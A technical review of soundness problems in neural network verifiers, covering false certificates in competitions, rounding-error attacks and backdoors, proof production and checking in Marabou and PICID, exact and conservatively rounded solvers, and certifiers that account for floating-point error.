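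The α,β-CROWN team entered a version called SoundnessBench in the 2025 competition. It uses a plain network with standard operations, so an unusual architecture cannot explain a tool's wrong answer, and its counterexamples are meant to go undetected by standard attacks such as PGD. All 50 problems had a counterexample. The designers wrote that a certificate for any of them would probably indicate a bug.

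| Tool | Counterexamples found | False certificates | Points, no tolerance | Points, tolerance 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

Without the tolerance, the organisers scored all 30 false certificates as correct, although the benchmark's description ruled them out. If they had used the known answers, they would have recorded at least 92 errors under that rule instead of 62.

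The cause of the 30 false certificates is uncertain. A tolerance of 10^−6 changed the scores, so the counterexamples submitted for these problems presumably came within a millionth of violating the property when the organisers ran them. Rounding could hide a violation that small, but the bug that the designers expected is also a plausible cause. α,β-CROWN's perfect result also warrants some caution, because its own team supplied the benchmark.

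### Errors that nobody contradicts

On most benchmarks, a false certificate is recorded as an error only if another tool finds a counterexample. A tool that wrongly certifies a property earns 10 points if all the others time out. The same happens if several tools make the same mistake, which is more likely when they share components. SuperSimple, for example, uses a bound-propagation library from the α,β-CROWN team, and several tools depend on Gurobi.

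The recorded errors therefore tend to involve counterexamples that are fairly easy to find. These are the least worrying errors for a user, because running an ordinary attack alongside the verifier would expose them. A complete verifier is most useful where attacks fail, which is also where the competition is least able to catch a false certificate.

The choice of problems can make this worse. To avoid easy problems, the designers of a vision transformer benchmark removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2025 three tools issued 275 certificates on it and no tool found a counterexample, so the absence of recorded errors there is almost no evidence of soundness. The same team deliberately kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18%, in its benchmark of small colour photographs, where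 NNV's 19 errors were found.

The 2026 rule does not count many of the errors that rounding is most likely to cause. On the digit that all five of Jia and Rinard's implementations misclassified, four of them put the wrong class ahead by less than 4 × 10^−7. If ONNX Runtime rounded such a margin the other way, the image would earn points as a counterexample, but the false certificate would earn points too. This is fair to competitors who cannot control how the organisers' software rounds, but it makes a low error count poor evidence that rounding is harmless.

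Both competition reports propose using known answers where they exist. That would have caught the false certificates on SoundnessBench, but it cannot help with ordinary networks, for which nobody knows the answer in advance. In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof with every certificate.

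## Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that none exists, the user has nothing to test. Developers of logic solvers faced this problem earlier, and their programs now commonly output a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check.

The rounding attacks helped bring this practice to neural networks. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard's attack when they warn that rounding errors "could potentially compromise the verifier's soundness". They knew of no verifier at the time that could prove its claim that no counterexample exists. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues cite the same attack and write that bugs and numerical imprecision "can be exploited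 to generate unsound results".

Another option is to prove the verifier's code correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature complete verifier. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rocq-NN-Roll, a verifier built this way, can handle only networks with a few neurons. A proof checker is much smaller than a verifier because it doesn't have to search.

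### Multipliers that prove infeasibility

For a linear program, the proof is a list of multipliers. Consider the constraints

x + y ≤ 1,

−2x − 2y ≤ −3.

Twice the first plus the second gives 0 ≤ −1, so no x and y satisfy both. Farkas's lemma states that every infeasible set of linear inequalities has multipliers like the 2 and 1 used here. For constraints Ax ≤ b and a list of multipliers λ, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the three conditions that a checker tests:

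λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = 0,  λᵀb < 0.

The first condition keeps every inequality pointing the same way, the second makes the variables cancel, and the third leaves a contradiction. Multipliers can also prove a bound. If λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β, then gᵀx cannot exceed β. A verifier needs such bounds on the range of a neuron or the smallest margin.

The solver can find the multipliers by any method, even one that rounds at every step, as long as the multipliers it outputs pass the test in exact arithmetic. Every floating-point number is a fraction, so a program that calculates with fractions can run the test without rounding.

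Rounded multipliers often fail the second condition by a tiny amount, because the variables no longer cancel exactly. The verifier Marabou uses a version of the lemma that tolerates this error. It describes the linear part of the network by equations AV = 0, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable, and stores one multiplier per equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0. The checker finds the largest value the left side can take by setting each variable to its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and to its lower bound if it is negative. If that value is below 0, the equation cannot hold, so the constraints are infeasible. A tiny leftover coefficient barely changes this value unless its variable can be very large.

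### From a search to a tree

Verifying a ReLU network takes more than one linear program, because each ReLU can be on or off. Isac and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes f₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), and the second computes the output, f₂ = max(−2f₁, 0). A verifier must show that the output cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5. It splits on the first neuron and then, if necessary, on the second, which gives three cases.

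- If the first neuron is off, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is on and the second is off, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are on, the second neuron's input is −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2. But a neuron that is on needs an input of at least 0.

The proof is a tree with these three cases as its leaves. The checker checks that each split covers both states of a ReLU in the network and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the splits.

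Verifiers also use ReLUs to tighten bounds without splitting. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. No combination of the linear equations proves this step, so the tree stores it as a lemma, with the multipliers that prove the starting bound and the name of the rule applied. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Proofs can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, which largely determines the size of a Marabou proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Better engineering is unlikely to remove this problem entirely. Isac and colleagues (2022) point out that a method that always gave short proofs would show that NP = coNP, which is a major open question in complexity theory.

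### A false proof and its rejection

The one-input network shows what a checker would do with a false certificate. Its neuron C computes max(ωB − ωK + 1, 0), where B is at most 1, K is always 1 and ω is at least 2^54. If the query is whether C can be at least 0.5, the correct answer is yes, because C is 1 at x = 0.25.

Suppose absorption makes a verifier lose the 1, so it concludes that C can't exceed 0 and has to write a proof that C never reaches 0.5. It splits on whether C is on or off. If C is off, its output is 0, which contradicts C ≥ 0.5, so that leaf is correct. If C is on, its output equals ωB − ωK + 1, and the verifier relies on its rounded upper bound of 0. The table shows the proof for this leaf with ω = 2^54. Each expression in the first column is at least 0 if the constraints hold.

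| Expression | Multiplier | Constant it adds | Exact total so far | Total so far in binary64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB − ωK + 1 − C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − B | ω | ω | ω + 1 | ω |
| K − 1 | ω | −ω | 1 | 0 |
| C − 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The terms with B, K and C cancel, leaving only the constants. Since every expression is at least 0 and no multiplier is negative, the total must be at least 0. The verifier gets −0.5, treats this as a contradiction and closes the leaf. The exact checker gets 0.5, finds no contradiction and rejects the proof.

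No other multipliers would make this proof valid. The input 0.25 satisfies every constraint in the leaf, so any valid combination of those constraints totals at least 0 at that input.

The multipliers would fail the exact test whichever rounding error in the solver produced them, so a checker doesn't need to determine the cause, which the 2021 experiments left uncertain. But the checker must avoid rounding errors of its own. If it added the four constants in binary64, in the order shown, it would also get −0.5 and accept the proof.

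### Proof production in Marabou

Isac and colleagues (2022) added proof production to Marabou, which has its own simplex solver. The simplex method derives new equations by adding multiples of the original ones, so Marabou can record the multipliers as it runs. For each variable, it keeps one list of multipliers that justifies the current lower bound and another that justifies the upper bound, and it updates them when the bounds change. Storing a separate proof for each change would take too much memory, because Marabou may tighten bounds thousands of times in one run.

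The test used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Testing four properties on each network gave 180 queries, and Marabou reported that 113 of them had no counterexample. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof usually took less time than finding it.

The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the 113 proofs, or about one in 19,000. But a single rejected leaf invalidates a proof, so 16 of the 113 proofs failed. One query accounted for many of the rejected leaves, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations are numerically difficult.

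Slight errors in the verifier's multipliers can cause a leaf to be rejected even when it is infeasible, so a rejection does not show that the property is false. Isac and colleagues therefore passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved every one infeasible in less than 20 seconds. In the false proof above, such a solver could return x = 0.25, the counterexample the verifier missed.

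Dividing the work this way makes exact solving practical. In preliminary tests for *PICID*, cvc5 could not solve a single ACAS Xu query on its own within two hours, but it needed only seconds for the leaves that remained after Marabou split the problem.

The low overhead does not account for the loss of several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which Isac and colleagues had to turn off because they could not yet produce proofs for them. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a later description of the tool, still lists proof production as compatible with only some of its features.

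### A checker that calculates exactly

The checker in the 2022 test was not exact, because it used floating-point arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes Marabou's checker as a C++ program that works this way. Isac and colleagues had argued that checking is numerically more stable than solving because it requires no division. Avoiding division gives little protection against an attacker, since the false proof for neuron C uses only multiplication and addition.

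Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. They proved that a leaf has no solution if its multipliers pass the test. They also proved that the two sides of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that all eight of Marabou's rules for deriving bounds from a ReLU are valid. They left the final theorem for future work; it would combine these results into a guarantee for the whole program.

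Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Both accepted every proof, so the test does not show how often the floating-point checker accepts a bad one. The floating-point checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the exact checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. They attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the theorems easier to prove, and expect other structures to be faster.

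### Smaller proofs

Memory was a more immediate obstacle than checking time. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) reran the 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 16 GB limit, and the proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of them. On the queries that every version solved, proofs contained an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers.

Marabou stores every lemma as it derives it, but most of them never contribute to a contradiction. The new method starts from each finished leaf, traces which lemmas its multipliers use, and deletes the rest. This alone shortened the ACAS Xu proofs by 80%, and queries no longer ran out of memory. Marabou proved 107 properties instead of 82, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit.

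A further step removes lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. If the checker's total at a leaf is −2 and a lemma accounts for only 1 of that, the total without the lemma is −1, which is still negative. Across six sets of benchmarks, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

This step may make a floating-point checker less reliable, because by design it brings the total closer to zero, where a small rounding error can change the sign. An exact checker makes no rounding errors, so the step doesn't affect its reliability.

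### Proofs in a standard format

PICID combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a logic solver that chooses the splits and learns from each contradiction which combinations of ReLU states it can skip. PICID writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so users can check them with Carcara, which other researchers developed. Carcara uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified it, but it has far less code than PICID.

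Marabou tests each list of multipliers before PICID writes it down. If the test fails, PICID leaves a marked gap in the proof, which a more precise solver can try to fill.

Isac and colleagues (2025) tested PICID on four sets of competition benchmarks. Running on 16 processor cores, PICID reported that 598 queries had no counterexample. Carcara accepted complete proofs for 527 of these (88%). Another three proofs had gaps, two were invalid, and 12 exceeded the checker's time or memory limit. PICID settled the remaining 54 queries during preprocessing and wrote no proofs for them. Isac and colleagues describe more than 99% of the proofs as valid, which is true only of those that Carcara finished checking.

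All but one of the gaps and invalid proofs came from a set of 20 queries about control systems. On one of these queries, PICID wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, whereas Marabou found one. Isac and colleagues suggest numerical instability as a possible cause. PICID's proof had gaps, which marked the parts of the search where the error could have occurred. A user who required a complete proof would therefore have rejected this false certificate, which arose on an ordinary benchmark.

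Neither of the two invalid proofs is evidence of a false certificate. PICID was the only version of the tool to solve those queries, so there was no other answer to compare.

The table compares PICID with two other proof-producing verifiers on the 180 ACAS Xu queries.

| Verifier | Reported no counterexample | Proof accepted | Proof with gaps | Check exceeded limits | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
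| Marabou, writing Alethe proofs | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 0 | 22 | 55 |

NeuralSAT solved the most queries. For those without a counterexample, it took 76 seconds on average, compared with 618 for PICID. It is faster because it uses methods that over-estimate the network's outputs, but a detailed proof of such steps is hard to write. Its proofs therefore leave more work for the checker, which took an average of 47 minutes per proof, compared with 17 for PICID's.

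The NeuralSAT checker also does that work by repeatedly calling a floating-point MILP solver, so its acceptance of a proof is much weaker evidence than Carcara's. If a network makes MILP solvers miss a solution, as the one-input network did with three of them, the checker could miss it too.

### Exact mixed-integer solvers

MIPVerify uses a MILP solver for its main search, so the most direct fix would be to use a solver that makes no rounding errors. Calculating everything in fractions is slow, because the numerators and denominators can grow very long. Daniel Steffy and Kati Wolter described a faster approach in 2013. An ordinary floating-point solver does most of the calculation, and the program then corrects each approximate result to a bound that holds exactly. It solves a relaxation in fractions only when the correction is not good enough. The exact version of SCIP works this way.

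Exact SCIP can also record its search in VIPR, a certificate format for MILPs. A VIPR file starts with the original constraints and then lists derived ones, each with a reason that a checker can confirm from the lines before it. A new constraint may be a weighted sum of earlier ones, as in a Farkas proof. It may also follow from a variable being a whole number, as when 2x ≤ 3 becomes x ≤ 1. For a split, the file lists a ≤ 0 as an assumption in one branch and a ≥ 1 in the other. If both branches lead to the same constraint, the next line can list it without either assumption. A proof of infeasibility ends with a contradiction that depends on no assumptions.

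Jia and Rinard discussed exact MILP solvers as a repair in 2021 and raised three objections.

The first was speed. Nobody had studied how such solvers would cope with the amount of calculation in a neural network, and Jia and Rinard doubted that they would perform well enough. Eifler and Gleixner's revision of exact SCIP was several times faster than the original and solved nearly three times as many general benchmark problems within two hours, but those problems did not involve neural networks. The results for Marabou and PICID are more relevant because they show that exact checking is practical for networks of up to about 1,000 neurons, though MIPVerify has handled much larger ones.

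Their second objection was that the verifier must also calculate exactly when it prepares the MILP, including when it computes the bounds on each neuron. For example, after MIPVerify wrongly removed neuron C from the one-input network, the remaining problem really was infeasible. An exact solver would have confirmed this and a VIPR checker would have accepted the proof, but the certified claim about the original network would still have been false.

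Proof certificates can close this gap if they also cover the bounds. Each bound from a linear program has its own multipliers, so a verifier could output them for the checker to test before anything else relies on the bound. For C, the checker would find an upper limit of 1 instead of 0 and reject the removal. Marabou already does this, using lemmas, for bounds it derives during the search.

The third objection was that an exact result is valid only for an exact implementation of the network, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that provided one. A better solver cannot fix this problem, which lies in the program that runs the network.

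### From the network file to the constraints

A valid proof shows only that the constraints given to the checker have no solution. Someone still has to establish that those constraints describe the network in the file.

In PICID, the verifier itself writes the list of assumptions. Marabou's preprocessing first converts the network and the property into equations and bounds, and Isac and colleagues state that their proofs do not cover this step. If preprocessing made a bound slightly too tight, the bound could enter the proof as an assumption, and Carcara would accept it. For the 54 queries that PICID settled during preprocessing, the user has to trust the verifier's answer.

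A small separate program could redo the translation. The weights in the file are exact numbers, so the program could write one equation per neuron without rounding, and the checker could require the proof to start from those equations. The program would have to avoid simplifying the equations in floating point, because merging the constants −ω and 1 in neuron C, for example, would lose the 1 before the proof began.

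Even a perfect translation describes the network as computed in real arithmetic. Isac and colleagues acknowledge in *Proof Minimization* that verifiers "currently assume ideal mathematical implementation" of the network. An exact checker, like an exact verifier, would therefore accept correct proofs for networks with backdoors that trigger only under a particular machine's rounding, and possibly for some of Jia and Rinard's dimmed images.

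The two networks can also differ in whether a counterexample exists. An exact solver may return an input such as 1/3, which no binary floating-point format can represent. The property then fails for the real-arithmetic network, but it may still hold for the executed network if it correctly classifies every representable input nearby.

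## Verifiers that round to the safe side

A verifier can use floating point instead of exact fractions and still avoid false certificates, as long as rounding can only loosen its bounds. Jia and Rinard expected this approach to take less computation than exact solving. They described the result as sound and "nearly complete". It is not fully complete because a verifier that allows for rounding cannot certify a property that holds by less than the allowance.

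### A lower bound from inaccurate multipliers

Neumaier and Shcherbina, who published the 20-variable problem that defeated many solvers, showed in the same 2004 paper how to get a guaranteed bound from an ordinary LP solver. Suppose a verifier needs a lower bound on a margin cᵀx, where x can be anything that satisfies

Ax ≥ b,  l ≤ x ≤ u.

Take any list of multipliers y, one for each constraint in Ax ≥ b, with no negative entries. Let r = c − Aᵀy. This residual is the part of the margin that the weighted constraints do not account for. Then

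cᵀx = yᵀAx + rᵀx ≥ yᵀb + rᵀx,

because y ≥ 0 and Ax ≥ b. The verifier does not know x, but it knows the bounds on each variable, so it can use the smallest value that each product rⱼxⱼ can take:

cᵀx ≥ yᵀb + Σ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

This bound holds for any nonnegative multipliers y, so the solver can calculate them in ordinary floating point. Inaccurate multipliers only make the bound looser.

The verifier must still guard against rounding error when it evaluates the formula. It calculates each rⱼ twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, which gives an interval that contains the exact value. For each j, it then takes the smallest product of a number in that interval and a value between lⱼ and uⱼ, and it rounds the final sum down.

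For example, minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to

x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2,

2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2,

with both variables between 0 and 1. The minimum is 4/3, at x₁ = x₂ = 2/3, and the best multipliers are 1/3 and 1/3. A solver that works with three decimal digits cannot store 1/3, so it returns something slightly different. The table gives the safe bound for three possible answers, with the formula evaluated exactly.

| Multipliers | yᵀb | Residual for each variable | Safe bound |
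|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333 and 0.333 | 1.332 | 0.001 | 1.332 |
| 0.334 and 0.334 | 1.336 | −0.002 | 1.332 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, yᵀb alone is higher than the true minimum of 1.333…, so a verifier that relied on it could issue a false certificate. The residuals correct this, since each variable can be as large as 1 and each residual can therefore lower the total by 0.002.

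If the verifier also has only three digits, it adds 0.334 and 0.668 and gets an interval from 1.00 to 1.01, so each residual is between −0.01 and 0. It then rounds 1.336 down to 1.33 and subtracts 0.01 for each variable to get 1.31, which is a looser but still valid bound.

The size of the correction depends on the variable bounds. If both variables could reach 1,000, the second row would give −2.664, and if they had no upper bounds, it would give no result. Robustness problems have the necessary bounds because every pixel and neuron has a limited range.

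### Safe bounds throughout a search

A MILP solver can use this formula at every leaf of its search and discard a branch only if the safe bound justifies it. To prove that a leaf is infeasible, the solver sets c to zero. If the formula then gives a positive lower bound on 0, the constraints contradict each other. Marabou's proof checker treats leftover coefficients in much the same way.

In the false proof about neuron C, the constants were 1, ω, −ω and −0.5, with ω = 2^54, and a negative total would have closed the leaf. Ordinary binary64 arithmetic gave −0.5. Rounding up, the safe direction here, gives running totals of 1, 2^54 + 4, 4 and 3.5, because the next binary64 number above 2^54 is 2^54 + 4. The final total is positive, so the leaf correctly stays open.

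As with exact solvers, safe checks at the leaves of the search are not enough if an earlier step has removed the solution, so the bounds on each neuron and any presolve simplifications must also be conservative. In 2021 Jia and Rinard described the existing conservative solvers as slow and knew of no one who had used them to verify neural networks.

With all these steps protected, the certificates are sound for the real-arithmetic network. Their soundness depends only on the verifier's machine rounding in the requested direction. They do not cover rounding errors on the machine that later runs the network.

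### Allowing for the network's own rounding

Bound propagation can account for rounding error in both the verifier and the network. DeepZ and DeepPoly use directed rounding for their own calculations and add error terms for the network's. The error terms follow a method that Antoine Miné published in 2004 for analysing ordinary programs, which replaces each floating-point operation with the exact operation plus an interval containing its possible error. In binary32, for example, the computed value of 0.7p lies between 0.7p(1 − u) and 0.7p(1 + u), where u is about 6 × 10^−8, apart from a tiny absolute error near zero. The analysis can therefore treat 0.7 as a narrow range of coefficients and propagate its formulas through the network as before.

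Murray describes how GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, rounds to the safe side. DeepPoly bounds each neuron from above and below by linear formulas in the previous layer's neurons, then substitutes backwards until the bounds depend only on the input pixels. GPUPoly rounds each product to the nearest representable number, then widens the result by one representable number in each direction. It adds the products with directed rounding. It makes no separate allowance for rounding error in the network's additions, because the analysis performs the same additions at the same precision and rounds them outward.

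According to a comment in GPUPoly's source code, the result covers additions in any order, and Murray assumes that it does. The earlier example of 2^53 and nine 1s suggests otherwise, because GPUPoly's widening fails on it, as DeepZ's does.

The guarantee therefore holds for a network that uses the same precision and order of addition as the analysis and computes ordinary sums of products. Winograd convolutions, for example, don't meet the last condition. Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

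### Finishing the search without an ordinary solver

Bound propagation alone is incomplete. Developers often make it complete by passing undecided cases to a MILP solver, but Tsao and Talbot warn that this can lose the guarantee. Directed rounding ensures that the solver receives valid bounds, but it doesn't prevent errors in the solver itself. If the solver misses a solution, the certificate is false, as when RefinePoly missed the 2021 backdoor.

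One remedy is to require a safe bound at each leaf. Another is to split the problem into smaller pieces and apply bound propagation to each piece, without a MILP solver. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, takes this second approach on a GPU. It stores an interval for every pixel and neuron and represents a ReLU directly as a maximum, so it needs no binary variables or big-M constants.

JET narrows the intervals by working both forwards and backwards through the network. Suppose it must check whether y = max(2p − 3q, 0) can reach 1, with p and q between 0 and 1. Working backwards, JET finds that 2p − 3q must be at least 1, so p must be at least 1/2 and q at most 1/3. Binary floating point cannot represent 1/3 exactly, so JET rounds that limit up to keep every solution inside the interval.

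If narrowing does not settle the question, JET tests the midpoint of the remaining region as a possible counterexample. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the widest input interval and examines both halves. It stops splitting a region once every side is at most 10^−6 wide and marks it as unknown. It certifies the property only if it has eliminated every region, so a property that barely holds may remain undecided. A user can set a smaller width limit and try again.

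These certificates would be sound for the real-arithmetic network, because the intervals enclose exact values. They do not cover the network when it runs on a machine that adds in another order. JET is also far from practical, since it timed out on seven of the nine SAT-ReLU problems. Splitting the inputs is especially slow for images, since halving each pixel's range once in an MNIST digit would produce 2^784 regions. Tsao and Talbot attribute the timeouts to loose intervals and to the way JET breaks every sum into three-variable constraints, and they plan to replace both.

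### Libraries that offer no choice of rounding

PyRAT cannot use directed rounding when it runs on a GPU because PyTorch has no option there to round one matrix product down and another up.

Nvidia's programming interface lets developers choose the rounding direction for individual operations, and GPUPoly uses this feature. PyTorch's matrix routines don't offer that choice, so developers who need it have to write their own and give up the heavily optimised ones that make PyTorch attractive.

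A verifier can still use an ordinary library if it rounds to nearest and then adds a proven limit on the error. Murray does this for the matrix norms that determine L, the upper limit on how fast a margin can change. His program multiplies the matrices in binary64, calculates how wrong the products could be, and raises the result by that amount. For the CIFAR-10 network this took 19.5 seconds, compared with many hours in exact fractions, and the norms matched the exact program's to within 4 parts in 100 billion.

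The error limit assumes that the library multiplies and adds in binary64. A GPU setting that silently reduces the precision of the numbers, like the one PyTorch uses by default for binary32 convolutions, would violate that assumption.

### Putting the rounding into the constraints

FMIPVerify, which Yang, Chen and colleagues presented in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), aims at the executed network. According to Murray, it builds the MILP from intervals of real numbers that enclose the network's floating-point behaviour. For the earlier neuron x = 2p − 3q, such an encoding could replace the equation with

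2p − 3q − e ≤ x ≤ 2p − 3q + e,

where e is an upper limit on the rounding error. If no solution exists even with this freedom, no machine whose errors stay within e can violate the property.

Even if such an encoding is sound for the executed network, the solver's answer may not be. With p and q between 0 and 1, the standard error bound gives an e of about 6 × 10^−7 in binary32. That is less than the default feasibility tolerance of 10^−6 in Gurobi and CPLEX, so the solver's inaccuracy can exceed the error the constraint allows for. An ordinary solver can also miss a solution entirely.

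Size is a further limit. Yang and colleagues tested FMIPVerify on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) announces two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, from the University of Szeged group that built the 2021 and 2025 backdoors. Both use a new algorithm for sums whose result depends on the order of addition, and Szász reports that they are the only verifiers that can bound the group's numerical backdoors. The announcement does not explain the algorithm or give its running time, and the group was still preparing the work for publication in February 2026.

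The claim that no other approach can handle these backdoors seems too strong, because the earlier calculation showed that the standard error bound for a sum is wide enough to expose Order3. The more important question is how many certificates for ordinary networks still hold under the new algorithm.

### A deduction for rounding at both inputs

Murray has measured that cost for his own certifier. It accepts an input x at radius r if

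m̂(x) − L · r − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the executed network computes at x. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and E₂ bounds the error at any other input within r of x. The exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E₁. Moving the input by up to r lowers the exact margin by at most L · r. The executed network's margin at the new input is at most E₂ below the exact one, so it stays positive.

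Murray calculates these limits one layer at a time. An error from the previous layer can grow by a factor of at most about the layer's norm, and the layer then adds new rounding errors in proportion to the size of its values. If the norm is 2, the incoming error is at most 10^−6 and the new error is at most 5 × 10^−7, then the outgoing error is at most 2.5 × 10^−6. Before each step, the certifier checks that no value can become too large for the number format, because the error model fails if one does.

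The resulting certificates are sound for the executed network, whatever the order of addition. They assume standard rounding to nearest and ordinary sums of products. The main theory also assumes that the machine keeps numbers close to zero at reduced precision instead of replacing them with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces them in both binary32 and binary64, so he ran his networks in NumPy. He also derived slightly larger error limits that cover TensorFlow's behaviour.

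Murray proved the main theory in Rocq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but nobody has formally verified the certifier, which is written in Python.

On the networks with cancelling biases of a million or more, the certifier issues no certificates at the standard radii. Murray had refuted only a small share of the earlier certificates for these networks, so the repair probably rejects many true ones too. That loss is acceptable for a network with such large rounding errors.

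### What soundness costs

In binary64, Murray's certifier and GPUPoly each certified exactly the same inputs with the allowance for rounding as without it. The allowance is still necessary in principle, since Murray found binary64 counterexamples at tiny radii, but for an ordinary network it is too small in binary64 to matter.

In binary32, the results depended heavily on the method. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the tool certified. The results in the columns headed "real" don't account for rounding in the network.

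| Network | Murray, real | Murray, binary32 | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, binary32 | GPUPoly, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

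EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters. Murray's certifier kept 76.6% to 99.9% of its real-arithmetic results, while GPUPoly's binary32 analysis certified almost nothing on four of the five networks.

Part of GPUPoly's loss comes from doing the analysis itself in binary32, because the outward rounding accumulates as GPUPoly substitutes back through the layers. Murray therefore also tried a version that calculates in binary64 but widens each product by the binary32 error. This version is unsound because it omits some of the network's rounding, but it shows that GPUPoly would lose heavily even with a more precise analysis. GPUPoly attaches an allowance to each product, and these allowances compound through the network, whereas Murray subtracts one total from the final margin.

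The comparison is biased in Murray's favour because training had kept L small in all five networks, which suits his method. GPUPoly might do better on networks trained differently. But GPUPoly also had the easier task, because the region it had to certify around each image lay entirely inside Murray's.

The binary32 figures for Murray's certifier come from its most precise mode, which also runs the network in binary64. This mode measures the difference between the binary32 and binary64 values at x, and it uses the actual size of each layer's values instead of a worst-case estimate. Without these measurements, the CIFAR-10 figure falls from 27.52% to 16.96%. On the other four networks, the measurements add less than two percentage points.

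CIFAR-10 is affected most because its inputs are large compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the size of the values, while the ordinary deduction L · r grows with the radius. On CIFAR-10, an input's length is typically about 207 times the radius, and the deduction for rounding is slightly larger on average than L · r. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers, but its ratio is 35 and its rounding deduction is only 8% of L · r. Network size matters less. When Murray widened the layers of a physics classifier from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss without measurements rose from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, and the measurements recovered about four-fifths of it.

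The certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after up to 91 seconds of preparation per network. GPUPoly took about 90 to 630 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Neither method certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic, so this repair does not yet work for the formats with the largest rounding errors.

### Checking the program itself

A verifier can calculate the exact bits that the deployed program will produce, instead of allowing for every possible rounding error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, by Edoardo Manino and colleagues, tests this approach. They translated networks into C programs, which fix the order of addition that the ONNX file leaves open. They then checked properties of the C code with general program verifiers, which engineers use to find bugs in other software.

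Rounding can change the behavior of even a single activation function. SoftSign, defined as x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic. In binary32, however, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at the slightly larger input 15.0000029. A real-arithmetic certificate that the function never decreases is therefore false for the binary32 program.

The translation also changed some answers on ordinary competition problems. Verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 properties in two VNN-COMP benchmarks. For two of these properties, none of the 11 known counterexamples worked on the C program.

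Manino and colleagues tested eight program verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, allowing up to 900 seconds of processor time per problem. The problems ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

| Program verifier | Correct answers | False certificates | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 |
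| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All ten of PeSCo's false certificates were for networks built from logical formulas, like those in SAT-ReLU. Manino and colleagues do not identify the cause. Many of the false alarms occurred because the verifiers had no information about how the machine calculates functions such as the exponential. When the researchers supplied source code for these functions, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no errors on the 180 problems that use them.

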